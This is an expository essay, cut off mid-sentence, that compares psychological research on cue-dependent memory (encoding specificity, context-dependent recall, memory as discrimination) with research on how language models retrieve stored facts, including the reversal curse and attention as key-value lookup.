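# Cue-dependent memory retrieval as an explanation of context-dependent answers in language models

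## Why a model may give a fact to one question and withhold it from another

The facts a large language model gives depend a good deal on how someone asks for them. A model may state that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* as an illustration, not as a test result, but they and others have measured the same pattern with many other facts.

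People also sometimes fail to recall things they know. Someone who cannot produce an acquaintance's name may recall it later, or pick it out at once from a list. Memory holds much more than a person can bring back at any given moment (Koriat, 2000), and what comes back depends on the cue. A cue is anything present at the moment of recall that helps bring back a stored item, such as a word, a place or a question. For a language model, the cue is the prompt, the text that a user gives it. The comparison with human memory suggests that a model's failure on the Boardwalk question may be a failure of retrieval, but there are two other possible explanations.

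### Three explanations

According to the retrieval explanation, the model has stored the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk, but the question about the club is not enough for the model to recall it. Psychologists call this a retrieval failure. A better cue, perhaps a mention of Manchester in the early 1990s, might lead the model to the answer.

In philosophy, divided belief is a state of mind split into fragments that guide behaviour in different situations and may contradict one another. One fragment would supply answers about Oasis and another would supply answers about the Boardwalk, and the second might link the Boardwalk to a different band.

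The model may also never have stored the fact in the form needed to answer the question. Training may have taught it to recall the Boardwalk when given Oasis, but not Oasis when given the Boardwalk. That would be a learning failure, and no cue could make up for it.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Calderon and colleagues note that missing facts require larger models or more training data, while facts that a model has but can't retrieve require better ways of using what it already has. A divided belief would need a different remedy, because correcting the answer to one question could leave the contrary answer to another unchanged.

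"Belief" here means whatever state explains a model's answers. The word doesn't imply consciousness or a commitment to the truth of what the model writes. This narrow definition is useful because, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Reversal Curse*, training teaches language models to predict what people would write, not what is true. A model might therefore work out the reverse of a fact and still not produce it when prompted.

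### Available but not accessible

*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) gave psychologists terms and an experiment for distinguishing lost memories from those that are stored but cannot be retrieved. An item is available if it is still in memory, and accessible if the present cue can bring it back.

They played recorded word lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the results of 929 of them. Each list consisted of category names, each followed by one, two or four words from that category. For example, "weapons" came before "bomb" and "cannon". The lists held 12, 24 or 48 words, and students were told to remember these words but not the category names. Right after hearing a list once, half of each class wrote down the words they could remember on blank numbered lines (free recall). The other half had booklets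 that also listed the category names (cued recall). No student knew in advance which test they would take.

Both halves of the students had gone through the same thing until they opened their booklets, so on average their memories must have held the same words. Any difference in the scores had to come from the test.

Students given category names recalled more words than students without them on all nine lists. The gap was widest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words (73.6%) and the others about 16, a gain of 19.8 words, or 126%. On the easiest list, 12 words in three categories, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

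Guessing explains little of the advantage that category cues gave students on the one list Tulving and Pearlstone checked for it. A student who sees "weapons" can write "bomb" without remembering it, so some correct answers could be lucky. The list had 24 words in six categories and showed the smallest of the reliable differences between cued and uncued students. Cued students wrote 3.1 more words each than uncued students. Based on norms of what people say when they hear a category name, about 0.16 of those extra words should have been correct by luck. Cued students actually got 1.7 more words right, over ten times as many.

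They also gave everyone a second test with the category names. Students who had started with blank lines now recalled more words on every list except the easiest one. Students who had had the names from the start hardly changed, averaging 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second, so a second attempt alone made almost no difference. The names mainly helped students recall words from more categories. Once a student had recalled one word from a category, the number of words that followed from that category was the same with and without the printed names, averaging 2.32 across the lists with more than one word per category.

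In *The role of rehearsal and reminding in the recall of categorized word lists*, Ward and Tan (2023) tested 48 students on similar lists and again found that category cues improved recall when a list had six or eight categories, but not reliably when it had three. People can probably remember three categories without cues. Ward and Tan give more weight than most researchers to what people rehearse while they study, but they still consider retrieval failure the most common reason people leave out words in free recall.

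Two points from Tulving and Pearlstone's 1966 argument also apply to language models. The first is that recalling an item after a cue proves it was stored, but failing to recall it proves very little. Even the students given cues missed about a quarter of the longest list, and Tulving and Pearlstone left open whether those words had faded or could have been recalled with a stronger cue. They were also wary of comparing recall with recognition, which is picking the right answer when it is shown. A recognition test shows people the item they would have to produce in recall, so passing it does not show that they had stored enough to produce the item on their own.

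### What a language model stores and what it is given

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. Models that write in this way are called autoregressive, and the randomness is why the same question can draw different answers on different occasions. The probability of a whole text is the product of the separate steps:

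P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the vertical bar means "given". Each token depends only on the tokens before it.

Training runs this procedure over existing text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make that token more probable. The sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" thus trains the model to produce "Boardwalk" after words that include "Oasis", but not to produce "Oasis" after words about the Boardwalk. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pre-training) and can then continue on a smaller, chosen set (fine-tuning). Researchers can use fine-tuning to plant an invented fact in a model, so that they know exactly which wording it came from.

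After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions. Information can still reach the model through its context window, the text it can process at one time. The window holds the prompt and whatever the model has written so far, including any thinking (intermediate text it generates before its final answer).

When a prompt states a fact, the model can draw on any part of the exact wording as it answers, but it has no such sentence to go back to for a fact stored only in its weights. The weights are numbers that make some continuations more likely than others, and which ones they favor depends on how the training text was worded.

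In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning a model on facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, in which the name came before the description. Then they supplied a description and checked which of four names the model rated most probable, without listing the names in the prompt. Accuracy was close to zero. When they put the whole set of training sentences in the prompt of a model without this fine-tuning, accuracy was nearly perfect. The prompt also gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on a second set of facts built from nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but by a smaller margin.

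So the model could reverse such a sentence when the prompt contained it, which rules out a general inability to reverse statements. This does not show whether the reverse fact was missing from the weights or was stored there but the model could not retrieve it from the question.

### Missing or out of reach

A model trained on "A is B" fails to answer with A when asked about B, a finding known as the reversal curse. Researchers disagree about whether the model failed to learn the reverse or fails to recall it. Berglund and colleagues, who named the curse, wrote in their subtitle that such models "fail to learn" the reverse. Google Research, summarizing Calderon and Yona's *Empty shelves or lost keys* (2026), calls the curse "a recall problem."

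A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the answer, even though its training text implied it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that language models mostly lack what psychologists call latent learning, the ability to learn something that is of no use at the time. Rats showed this ability in experiments from 1929 onwards. When they were neither hungry nor thirsty, they explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it, but when they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. Suppose that a model's training contains "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question "Who did Plato teach?". The text also implies an answer to "Who taught Aristotle?", and a model with the text in its prompt could give that answer. The researchers argue that training on the first question will not in general store the answer to the second,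 even if the model has learned from other examples how to handle questions of that kind.

*RECALL* (2025) reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment, in which an eight-layer model learned three-token sequences standing for an entity, a relation and a feature. The model scored 0 on reversed sequences whose counterparts had been absent from training. The paper concludes that next-token training makes this kind of generalisation unachievable, but a toy model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. In the Gemini experiments, fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals, above chance, when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. The model may have used other facts in that body to reach the answer.

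Calderon and colleagues have the strongest evidence on the other side. They gave models the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and checked whether the models could supply it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro passed this test of storage for 95–98% of facts. When they answered without thinking, the same models could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 26–34% of facts. For nearly all the models, reverse questions were harder than direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no harder when they could choose it from four options.

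That result is hard to explain if the fact is simply absent, but it doesn't prove that the model stores the reverse direction. Completing a Wikipedia passage tests only the original direction. An option that reads "Oasis" is also a cue, because a model could go forward from it to the Boardwalk and find that it fits. Tulving and Pearlstone had the same difficulty with recognition. The studies behind the two explanations also used different material. An invented celebrity appears in training in one order and nowhere else, while a fact from Wikipedia may appear on many other pages, sometimes in the reverse order. Failure to learn the reverse direction could therefore explain the results for the celebrities, while failure to retrieve it could explain those for much of Wikipedia.

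### A gap, a guess or a contrary answer

Divided belief should look different from either of these, at least roughly. When retrieval fails, the result is a gap or a guess. The Toronto students left lines blank or filled them with words that fit the category but had not been on the list. Students in the cued group with 24 words in six categories wrote an average of 2.6 such words each. A model whose retrieval failed might likewise decline to answer, or name a plausible Manchester band and then a different one the next time. A model with a divided belief would consistently give the same contrary answer. It would name, say, the Stone Roses whenever the question started from the Boardwalk, however it was worded, and answer related questions as if that were true, while still placing the first Oasis gig at the club.

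A consistent wrong answer is a sign of divided belief only if it is specific to the question asked. After fine-tuning on the invented celebrities, Gemini always favoured names it had been trained to produce, whatever description it was given. Its wrong answers were consistent, but they reflected this general tendency rather than a conflicting belief about who directed which film.

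## How cues and context govern recall in people

Tulving and Pearlstone's students had already heard the category names on the recording when the names in the booklet helped them recall the words. "Weapons" may have brought back "bomb" because English speakers associate the two words, or because the students had just heard them together. If ordinary associations are enough, any related word should help a person who can't recall something. But if the cue has to have been part of the original experience, a related word may fail where an unrelated one works because it was part of that experience.

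### White as a cue for black

Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, tested two views of when a cue helps recall. The first, which they called associative continuity, holds that a word with a strong everyday link to the target (the word to be remembered) will help people recall it, whatever happened during study. Their own view, encoding specificity, holds that a cue helps only if the person stored the target in relation to that cue.

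The target words came from published tables of the words people say in response to other words. "White" is a strong cue for "black", and "train" is a weak one. In these tables, people gave the target in response to strong cues 42% of the time on average, and in response to weak cues 1% of the time.

In the first experiment, students at the University of Toronto saw 24 target words on a television screen for three seconds each. Some saw the words alone, while others saw a weak or a strong cue beside each one. Their recall sheets then had no cues, the weak cues or the strong cues, and no student knew in advance which sheet they would get. Each of the nine combinations of study and recall cues had its own group of 15 students. The table gives the average number of words each group recalled, out of 24.

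| Shown with the target at study | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Weak cue | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Strong cue | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

The weak cues helped only the students who had studied with them. For example, "train" helped students recall "black" only if they had studied the two words together.

The most important group studied "black" with the weak cue "train" and then received the strong cue "white". These students scored 13.9. If everyday associations were enough for recall, they should have done as well as the students who studied the targets alone and then received strong cues, who scored 19.0. If encoding specificity were strictly true, "white" should not have helped them, and they should have scored about 10.7. Thomson and Tulving admitted that the result confirmed neither view, but they suspected that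 some students had ignored the weak cues and studied the targets as if they had no cues.

Their second experiment made the weak cues harder to ignore. Students were first given two or three lists with the same weak cues at study and at test, so they learned to rely on them. They averaged 18.3 words on the first two lists. Then, without warning, some of them got a blank recall sheet and averaged 7.1 words, while two other groups got strong cues and averaged 5.4 and 5.5. A strong cue such as "white" now helped no more than a blank sheet. Strong cues did help students who had been studying lists without any cues, whose recall rose from about 11 words to more than 16 when the cues unexpectedly appeared.

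The sudden switch might have confused people, so a third experiment mixed both kinds of cue in every list and labelled the new cues as new on the recall sheet. The 24 students recalled 73% of the words when the same weak cue appeared at study and test, but only 33% when a strong cue replaced it at test, about the same as students had recalled without cues in the earlier experiments. Recall fell to 3% when a weak cue replaced a strong one, which fits the rival view better. Both switches remove the study cue, so encoding specificity alone doesn't explain why one lowered recall so much more than the other.

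The scores of about 5.5 out of 24 in the second experiment are also strange because guessing should have produced higher ones. People who have studied nothing answer a strong cue with the target 42% of the time, so a student who wrote down the first word that came to mind should have got about 10 right. The instructions asked for words the students remembered, and presumably many of them thought of "black" when they saw "white" but left it out because they did not remember it from the list.

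### Recalling a word after failing to recognise it

In 1973 Tulving and Thomson published experiments that revealed this hidden step. They were arguing against a popular theory that people recall something by generating candidates and then recognising the right one. If that theory is correct, anyone who can recall a word should also be able to recognise it.

Participants first studied target words paired with weak cues, such as "water" with the cue "whisky". The experimenters then gave them strong associates of the targets, such as "lake" for "water", and asked them to write down the words these brought to mind. Many of the words they wrote were targets. Next, participants marked the words they had written that they remembered from the study list, but they missed many of the targets. When they finally received the original weak cues, they recalled targets that they had just failed to recognise.

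Psychologists call this recognition failure of recallable words. It is surprising because a word ought to be the best cue for the memory of having seen it. Thomson and Tulving had already suggested a reason in 1970. A student stores a particular event in which "black" appeared beside "train", rather than the general concept of black, so the cue "white" need not match the record of that event, and neither need the word "black" alone. A recognition test therefore provides a cue that can fail, as any other memory test does, and someone who fails to recognise an item may still have it in memory.

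Researchers later tested famous surnames and found the usual recognition failure for common names such as Cooper, but almost none (1.4%) for names such as Kierkegaard, which belong to one well-known person. People are likely to interpret such a name the same way when they study it and when they are tested on it. The result also fits the older theory of generating and recognising quite well, so the 1973 experiments did not rule that theory out.

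The strict form of encoding specificity, which holds that an unstudied cue can never help recall, is doubtful. Harry Bahrick had already found that cues people saw only at the test could help them considerably, though Thomson and Tulving thought this might be partly because he had told people to guess. In 1975 Leo Postman reported that strong new cues did help people who had studied with weak ones, and another attempt to repeat the second Toronto experiment had the same result.

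There is better support for the milder claim that a cue present at study is more useful than its everyday associations would suggest. Lu and Goh (2009), in *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match*, gave 40 students in Singapore weakly related pairs such as "tea" and "pot". When the other words in the list were unrelated to the cue, students recalled 41% of the targets with the weak cue they had studied, 35% with a strong new cue and 17% with a weak new one. The studied cues' advantage over strong new ones was modest but reliable across the whole experiment. However, each kind of cue was used with a different set of words, which could explain part of the difference.

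Researchers also disagree about whether people given the wrong cue fail to retrieve the target or think of it but don't report it, since a blank on a recall sheet could mean either. In 2002 Philip Higham proposed comparing people who could leave blanks with people who had to answer every cue. The difference between the two groups helps to separate what comes to mind from what people are willing to report. Higham's paper argued that strong cues "are not necessarily weak", but a 2005 reply, *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory*, reached the opposite conclusion.

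### Divers, pools and the size of the context effect

People may also store details of the room they were in or the noise around them, and then recall more when they return to the same surroundings. This is called context-dependent memory, and the most famous evidence for it is an experiment that Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley published in 1975.

Godden and Baddeley had sixteen divers near Oban, in Scotland, listen to lists of 36 unrelated words, either on land or about seven metres down in cold open water. Four minutes later the divers recalled as many words as they could, either in the same place or in the other one. Each diver did all four combinations over four days. Recall was around 50% higher when the two places matched, according to Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory*. The same page raises the objection that getting in or out of the water may itself have disrupted memory.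 Godden and Baddeley tested this in a second experiment. Divers who learned words on land, went into the water and came back to land recalled about as many as divers who stayed on land, so the disruption of moving is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

Almost half a century passed before anyone published a replication. In *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, Murre (2021) recruited 16 experienced divers from clubs around Amsterdam and followed the original procedure as closely as he could. He found no reliable advantage for recalling words in the place where the divers had learned them. Divers recalled words learned on land equally well in both places, but they recalled words learned underwater better on land, the opposite of what the original result predicts. An addendum (Murre, 2022) corrected the statistical analysis, which strengthened his conclusion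 that the replication had failed. FORRT's *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication.

The replication differed from the original in ways that could have hidden an effect. Murre used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, which differs much less from dry land than the sea off Oban does. His divers did all four conditions in about an hour and a half, so words from earlier lists may have interfered with recall of later ones. A television crew was also filming, which may have distracted them, although the divers in the original study had distractions too, including a near miss with an amphibious army vehicle.

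The failure matters more if one expects a large effect. Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). A d of 0.8 counts as large. Murre calculated a d of at least 2.7 for the original diver study, and estimated that an exact repeat with 16 divers would have had more than a 99.9% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For context-dependent recall in general, he gives a typical d of about 0.25, citing a 2001 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Steven Smith and Edward Vela. The gap is wide, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the diver study compared divers with themselves, which removes the differences between people and makes d larger. With a d of 0.25, a person tested in the original surroundings would outscore a person tested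 elsewhere only about 57% of the time.

Murre tested sixteen divers, far too few to detect a small effect, so the result is good evidence against the enormous effect in the textbooks but weak evidence against context dependence itself. The effect now looks real but small, and whether it appears depends on the details of the experiment. Smith and Vela's review suggests that it shrinks when people pay little attention to their surroundings, and that picturing the original place can substitute for going back to it.

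More recent experiments in virtual reality hint at when context matters. Participants learned items in an underwater world or on Mars and recalled them better in the world where they had studied them. The advantage was larger for items they had judged relevant to that world. Encoding specificity would predict this, since a place should help most when a person has related the item to it during study. A diver has little reason to relate a list of unrelated words to the place where they study it.

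Context also matters less when better cues are available. Godden and Baddeley repeated their diving experiment in 1980 with a recognition test and found no effect of place. Murre notes that other researchers have since found context effects on recognition in some circumstances. The usual explanation for the difference between recall and recognition still seems reasonable. In free recall the surroundings may be one of the few cues a person has, whereas a recognition test presents the word itself, so the surroundings add little.

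A person's bodily state can also act as a cue. People who learned something while drunk recall more of it when drunk again than when sober, although alcohol makes learning worse. Psychologists call this state-dependent memory. It appears most clearly in free recall and tends to disappear when people have other reminders. A change of state, as well as place, may have affected the divers' recall off Oban, since pressure at seven metres could alter their physiology.

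### When a better match doesn't help

Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argued that recall depends on how well a cue picks out one memory from all the others it might bring back. A feature that all of those memories share doesn't help. Many psychologists concluded from these experiments that people remember more when the moment of recall more closely resembles the moment of learning. Nairne agreed that resemblance and better recall usually go together, but argued that the resemblance isn't the cause.

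Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, state this as a ratio. In symbols:

P(E₁ | X) = s(X, E₁) / [s(X, E₁) + s(X, E₂) + … + s(X, Eₙ)]

Here X is the cue, E₁ is the target, E₂ to Eₙ are the other memories that could be recalled instead, and s measures the cue's similarity to each memory. The probability of recalling the target is its similarity to the cue divided by the sum of all the memories' similarities to the cue, including the target's. A better match between the cue and the target raises the numerator, but it can raise the denominator by more.

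Suppose someone has studied ten word pairs, including "abort" with "donkey", and the other nine targets are also animals. The numbers here are invented. The cue "abort" has a similarity of 0.6 to "donkey" and 0.05 to each of the other nine targets, so the chance of recalling "donkey" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.45), or about 57%. Adding a second cue, "a four-footed animal", raises the similarity to 0.9 for "donkey" and 0.3 for each of the other nine, so the chance of recalling "donkey" falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 2.7), or 25%. If the other nine targets had been non-animals such as "finger" and "papaya", their similarity would have stayed at 0.05, and the second cue would have raised the chance to about 67%.

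Lu and Goh ran this experiment with 40 students and similar lists. When the other targets came from different categories, the second cue raised recall from 24% to 37%. When all the targets came from one category, recall was 28% with either one cue or two. As Nairne had predicted, the second cue no longer helped, but it didn't hurt recall as it did in the invented example. Students may have been able to ignore the category name and rely on "abort", which the simple ratio doesn't allow for.

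Poirier and colleagues found that adding a shared cue slowed people's answers, even though it recreated more of what they had learned. Their participants learned four nonsense words, each of which appeared 12 times with three coloured shapes. Two of the shapes were unique to that word, and the third also appeared with one of the others. At the test, people saw one or two shapes and chose the word. Accuracy averaged over 90% in every condition, but people were slower when they saw a unique shape together with the shared one than when they saw a unique shape alone. Seeing two shapes instead of one does not by itself explain the delay, because two unique shapes caused no reliable slowing. A second experiment, with first names as targets and adjectives as cues, produced the same pattern.

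There is also some evidence that repeating the study task at test can lower accuracy. In *Investigating the encoding-retrieval match in recognition memory*, Dewhurst and Knott had people either read words or generate them, for instance from anagrams, and then repeat or change the task at test. Repeating the task improved recognition when the same people did both tasks, but reduced it when separate groups did one task each. Nairne's argument helps explain why the benefit disappears, since someone who generated every word on a list gains nothing from the fact that a particular word was generated. It less easily explains why accuracy falls.

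Psychologists already knew that memories compete. A cue becomes less effective as it becomes linked to more items, which they call cue overload, and people take longer to retrieve a fact about something when they know more facts about it. Nairne rejected the habit of treating this competition as an optional complication. If he is right, a cue's fit with the target is not enough to predict how well the cue will work.

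This is still compatible with much of encoding specificity. A cue may need some overlap with the stored record to work at all, even though more overlap does not guarantee better recall. In another part of their study, Lu and Goh kept competition roughly equal across cues. The cues that students had studied kept their advantage, even in lists with many competitors, where they retrieved 24% of the targets, compared with 16% for strong new cues.

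### Is the principle circular?

Researchers cannot directly observe what a person stored along with a word, so a sceptic can object that encoding specificity explains every result too easily. The principle attributes a cue's success or failure to whether the person stored the word in relation to that cue. If the success or failure is the only evidence of what the person stored, the principle merely redescribes the result.

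In the first Toronto experiment, the cue "white" helped students recall "black" even when they had studied "black" alone and "white" had never appeared on their list. To reconcile this with encoding specificity, Thomson and Tulving had to assume that these students had thought of "white" while studying. That is plausible, but nobody recorded what the students were thinking, and one could have made the same assumption about any other cue, such as "train", if it had helped.

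The best reply to the charge that the principle is empty is to control the cue at study and make the prediction before the test. An experimenter who shows one group "black" with "train" and another group "black" alone knows that their experiences differed, whatever they later recall. According to the principle, "white" should not help people who stored "black" only in relation to "train". In Thomson and Tulving's first experiment, "white" did help a little. They suggested that students had ignored weak cues such as "train", which looked like the sort of excuse sceptics complain about. They then predicted that strong cues such as "white" would stop helping once students had learned to depend on the weak ones, and their second experiment confirmed this. The experiments in which strong cues kept helping count against the strict principle, but they also show that it can be tested.

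Experimenters can control what appears on a screen but not what a person makes of it, so a determined defender could explain away each of those later results by supposing that participants had thought of the strong cue after all. Word-association tables partly solve this problem because they come from people who never took the memory test. Researchers can use them to predict that someone who studies "black" alone is much more likely to think of "white" than of "train", and that "white" should therefore be the more useful cue, as it was in the first experiment.

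When one cue fails to retrieve an item, a second cue can show that the item was in memory. In Tulving and Thomson's experiments, people who failed to recognise "water" recalled it a little later when given the cue "whisky", which showed that they had stored it.

The similarities in Nairne's ratio must also be estimated independently of recall, because anyone who estimated them from how often people recalled each word could make the formula fit almost any result. Poirier and colleagues avoided this by deciding beforehand which shapes belonged to one word and which to two, so their prediction about slower answers could have turned out wrong. Everyday memory seldom allows such control. When a man returns to his childhood street and remembers an old neighbour's name, the street may well have prompted the memory, but he has no record of what he stored there and can't know whether he would have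 remembered the name anyway.

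## How a prompt reaches a stored fact in a language model

Researchers who study language models have two advantages over psychologists. They can record and change the numbers a model computes while it answers a question, which has let them follow a fact from the weights to the answer. They can also choose exactly what text the model learns from, which has let them test which cues will later retrieve a fact.

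### From the subject to the answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates these vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention first adds information to each vector from the vectors of earlier tokens. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then adds more, using that vector alone. After the last layer, the model uses the vector of the prompt's final token to compute the probability of every possible next token.

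A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The final token is "by", so information about Beats Music has to reach the vector for "by". Research in 2021 and 2022 suggested that models store such facts in their MLPs. Geva, Bastings and colleagues then traced the route from the MLPs to the answer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and tested each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

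Retrieval begins at the last token of the subject's name, here "Music", where the MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the token's vector. When Geva and colleagues converted such vectors into ranked lists of words, GPT-2's list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), a philosophical account of this process, distinguishes this recall from the MLPs' other job of combining features already in a vector.

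Next, the words that express the relation, "is owned by", pass their information to the final token, and attention then uses it to pick out the relevant attribute of the subject. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in somewhat earlier layers. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked word in at least one attention layer's update to the final token. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention had selected it from many candidates.

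The subject therefore works as a cue that brings up a broad set of attributes, and the relation works as a second cue that selects among them. When someone asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the subject is the club. If the early layers don't add Oasis to the vector for "Boardwalk", attention can't select it.

Newer models follow a similar route, but the fact doesn't sit in one place along it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" at each layer in turn to find the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Several layers usually had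 to process the name before that point, but the models could often skip some of the layers in between.

For about 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second, longer set of layers that could produce the same answer. They don't know whether models use these backup layers when nobody is interfering with them. If models do, they might still be able to recall a fact when one layer fails.

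The roles of MLPs and attention in recall also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLPs mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention mattered more in models based on Qwen. Their main comparison used small models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe recall as the sum of several mechanisms that work at the subject, the relation and the final token. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of attention heads, the units that run in parallel within each attention layer. The classifiers identified which of five relations a text expressed up to 91% of the time, using outputs from just before the model wrote the answer.

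Geva, Hochman, Choe and their colleagues all chose prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results describe successful recall and don't show which step fails when a model misses a fact.

### Attention as cue matching

The standard formula for attention is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model multiplies each token's vector by three sets of learned weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the model compares its query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. For each comparison, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a high score when they point in similar directions. It then divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to keep vectors with many entries from producing extreme scores. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that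 add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

In memory terms, the query is the cue, the key is the index entry the cue must match, and the value is the content a match retrieves. In a simplified version of the Beats Music example, the query at "by" matches the key at "Music", and the value at "Music" supplies "Apple".

The weight that a query q gives to token i is:

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / [exp(q·k₁ / √d) + … + exp(q·kₙ / √d)]

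This has the same form as the ratio that Poirier, Nairne and colleagues proposed for human recall. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the tokens compete for weight, raising the second token's score to 2 reduces the first token's weight to 47%, even though its own match with the query has not changed.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that human memory also stores keys separately from values. They compare keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain its text. They suggest that the hippocampus and the regions around it store the keys, while the neocortex stores the values. This separation allows keys to be easy to tell apart while values preserve detail. When they trained a toy memory to return the right content for each key, the keys for two kinds of content moved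 to opposite corners of the space, while the values came to match the content.

On this account, people forget mainly because the cue doesn't match the key of a value that is still stored, or matches too many other keys too. Gershman and colleagues cite experiments by Richard Shiffrin in which people studied a series of word lists and then recalled the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the latest one, so the newer words apparently hadn't displaced the older ones. In another study, people learned where words had appeared. Over time they recalled fewer locations, but they recalled those as precisely as before.

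Gershman and colleagues write that there is no decisive evidence that people ever permanently lose stored information. Such evidence would be very hard to get, because when one cue fails to retrieve a memory, a better cue might still succeed.

The key-value account also applies to facts in a model's weights. Many parts of a neural network are linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a table of weights. Kazuki Irie and colleagues showed that the output y of a linear layer after ordinary training equals:

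y = xW₀ + (x·x₁)e₁ + (x·x₂)e₂ + … + (x·x_N)e_N

W₀ stands for the weights before training, x₁ to x_N for the inputs the layer received during training, and e₁ to e_N for the corrections training made in response. Each training input acts as a key, and its correction as the value. The more a new input resembles a training input, the more strongly it retrieves the corresponding correction. This is close to encoding specificity, but the inputs are internal vectors, so two prompts that share few words can still produce similar inputs.

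Gershman and colleagues conclude that linear layers never forget their training inputs, though these may become inaccessible. The equation doesn't guarantee that a particular fact can be retrieved, because a layer keeps only the sum of its corrections, and some may cancel out or outweigh others.

### Swapping keys and values between prompts

In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) were guided by encoding specificity in testing whether queries, keys and values act as cues, indexes and contents. From CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, they made pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers. "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" would make a suitable pair. While a model processed the first prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the second. After the first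 token of the answer, the model went back to using its own keys and values. They tested Llama, Olmo, Qwen, Phi and GPT-NeoX models with 7 to 20 billion weights.

When Dinh and colleagues replaced only the values with the other prompt's, models gave the other prompt's answer between about 50% (Olmo 2) and about 90% (Qwen 2.5) of the time. When they replaced both the keys and the values, every model always gave that answer. Replacing only the keys didn't produce the other answer, but models gave the right one only about 30–40% of the time. Dinh and colleagues compare the result of replacing the keys to retrieval failure in people, and the result of replacing the values to hallucination, in which the cue finds a match but brings back the wrong content.

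The swaps show that values carry the content that attention delivers, but they do not show where the model stores its facts. The model computes the values from the prompt. By the time attention extracts an answer, earlier layers may already have added "English" to the vector for "Gates". Moving the value for "Gates" into the prompt about Merkel then moves a fact the model has already recalled, or perhaps just the identity of the subject. The weights that hold the fact stay the same. When both keys and values come from the other prompt, attention has almost nothing from the original prompt to deliver, so a rate of 100% is not surprising.

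The drop in accuracy with swapped keys is weaker evidence. Keys from another prompt may disrupt the model's processing in general, and equally large random changes to the keys might lower accuracy just as much. The swaps also change only what happens at recall, not what the model learned, so they can't test encoding specificity.

A second experiment by Dinh and colleagues comes closer because it used text that the models had memorised. They gave the models 512-token passages from public-domain books and kept those that a model could continue word for word. They then picked out words by the strength of their keys and set those keys to zero. In most models, they did this in only a few attention heads. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the words included "dormouse", "caterpillar" and "mushroom". They compared this list with one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and one from an existing method for explaining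 a model's output.

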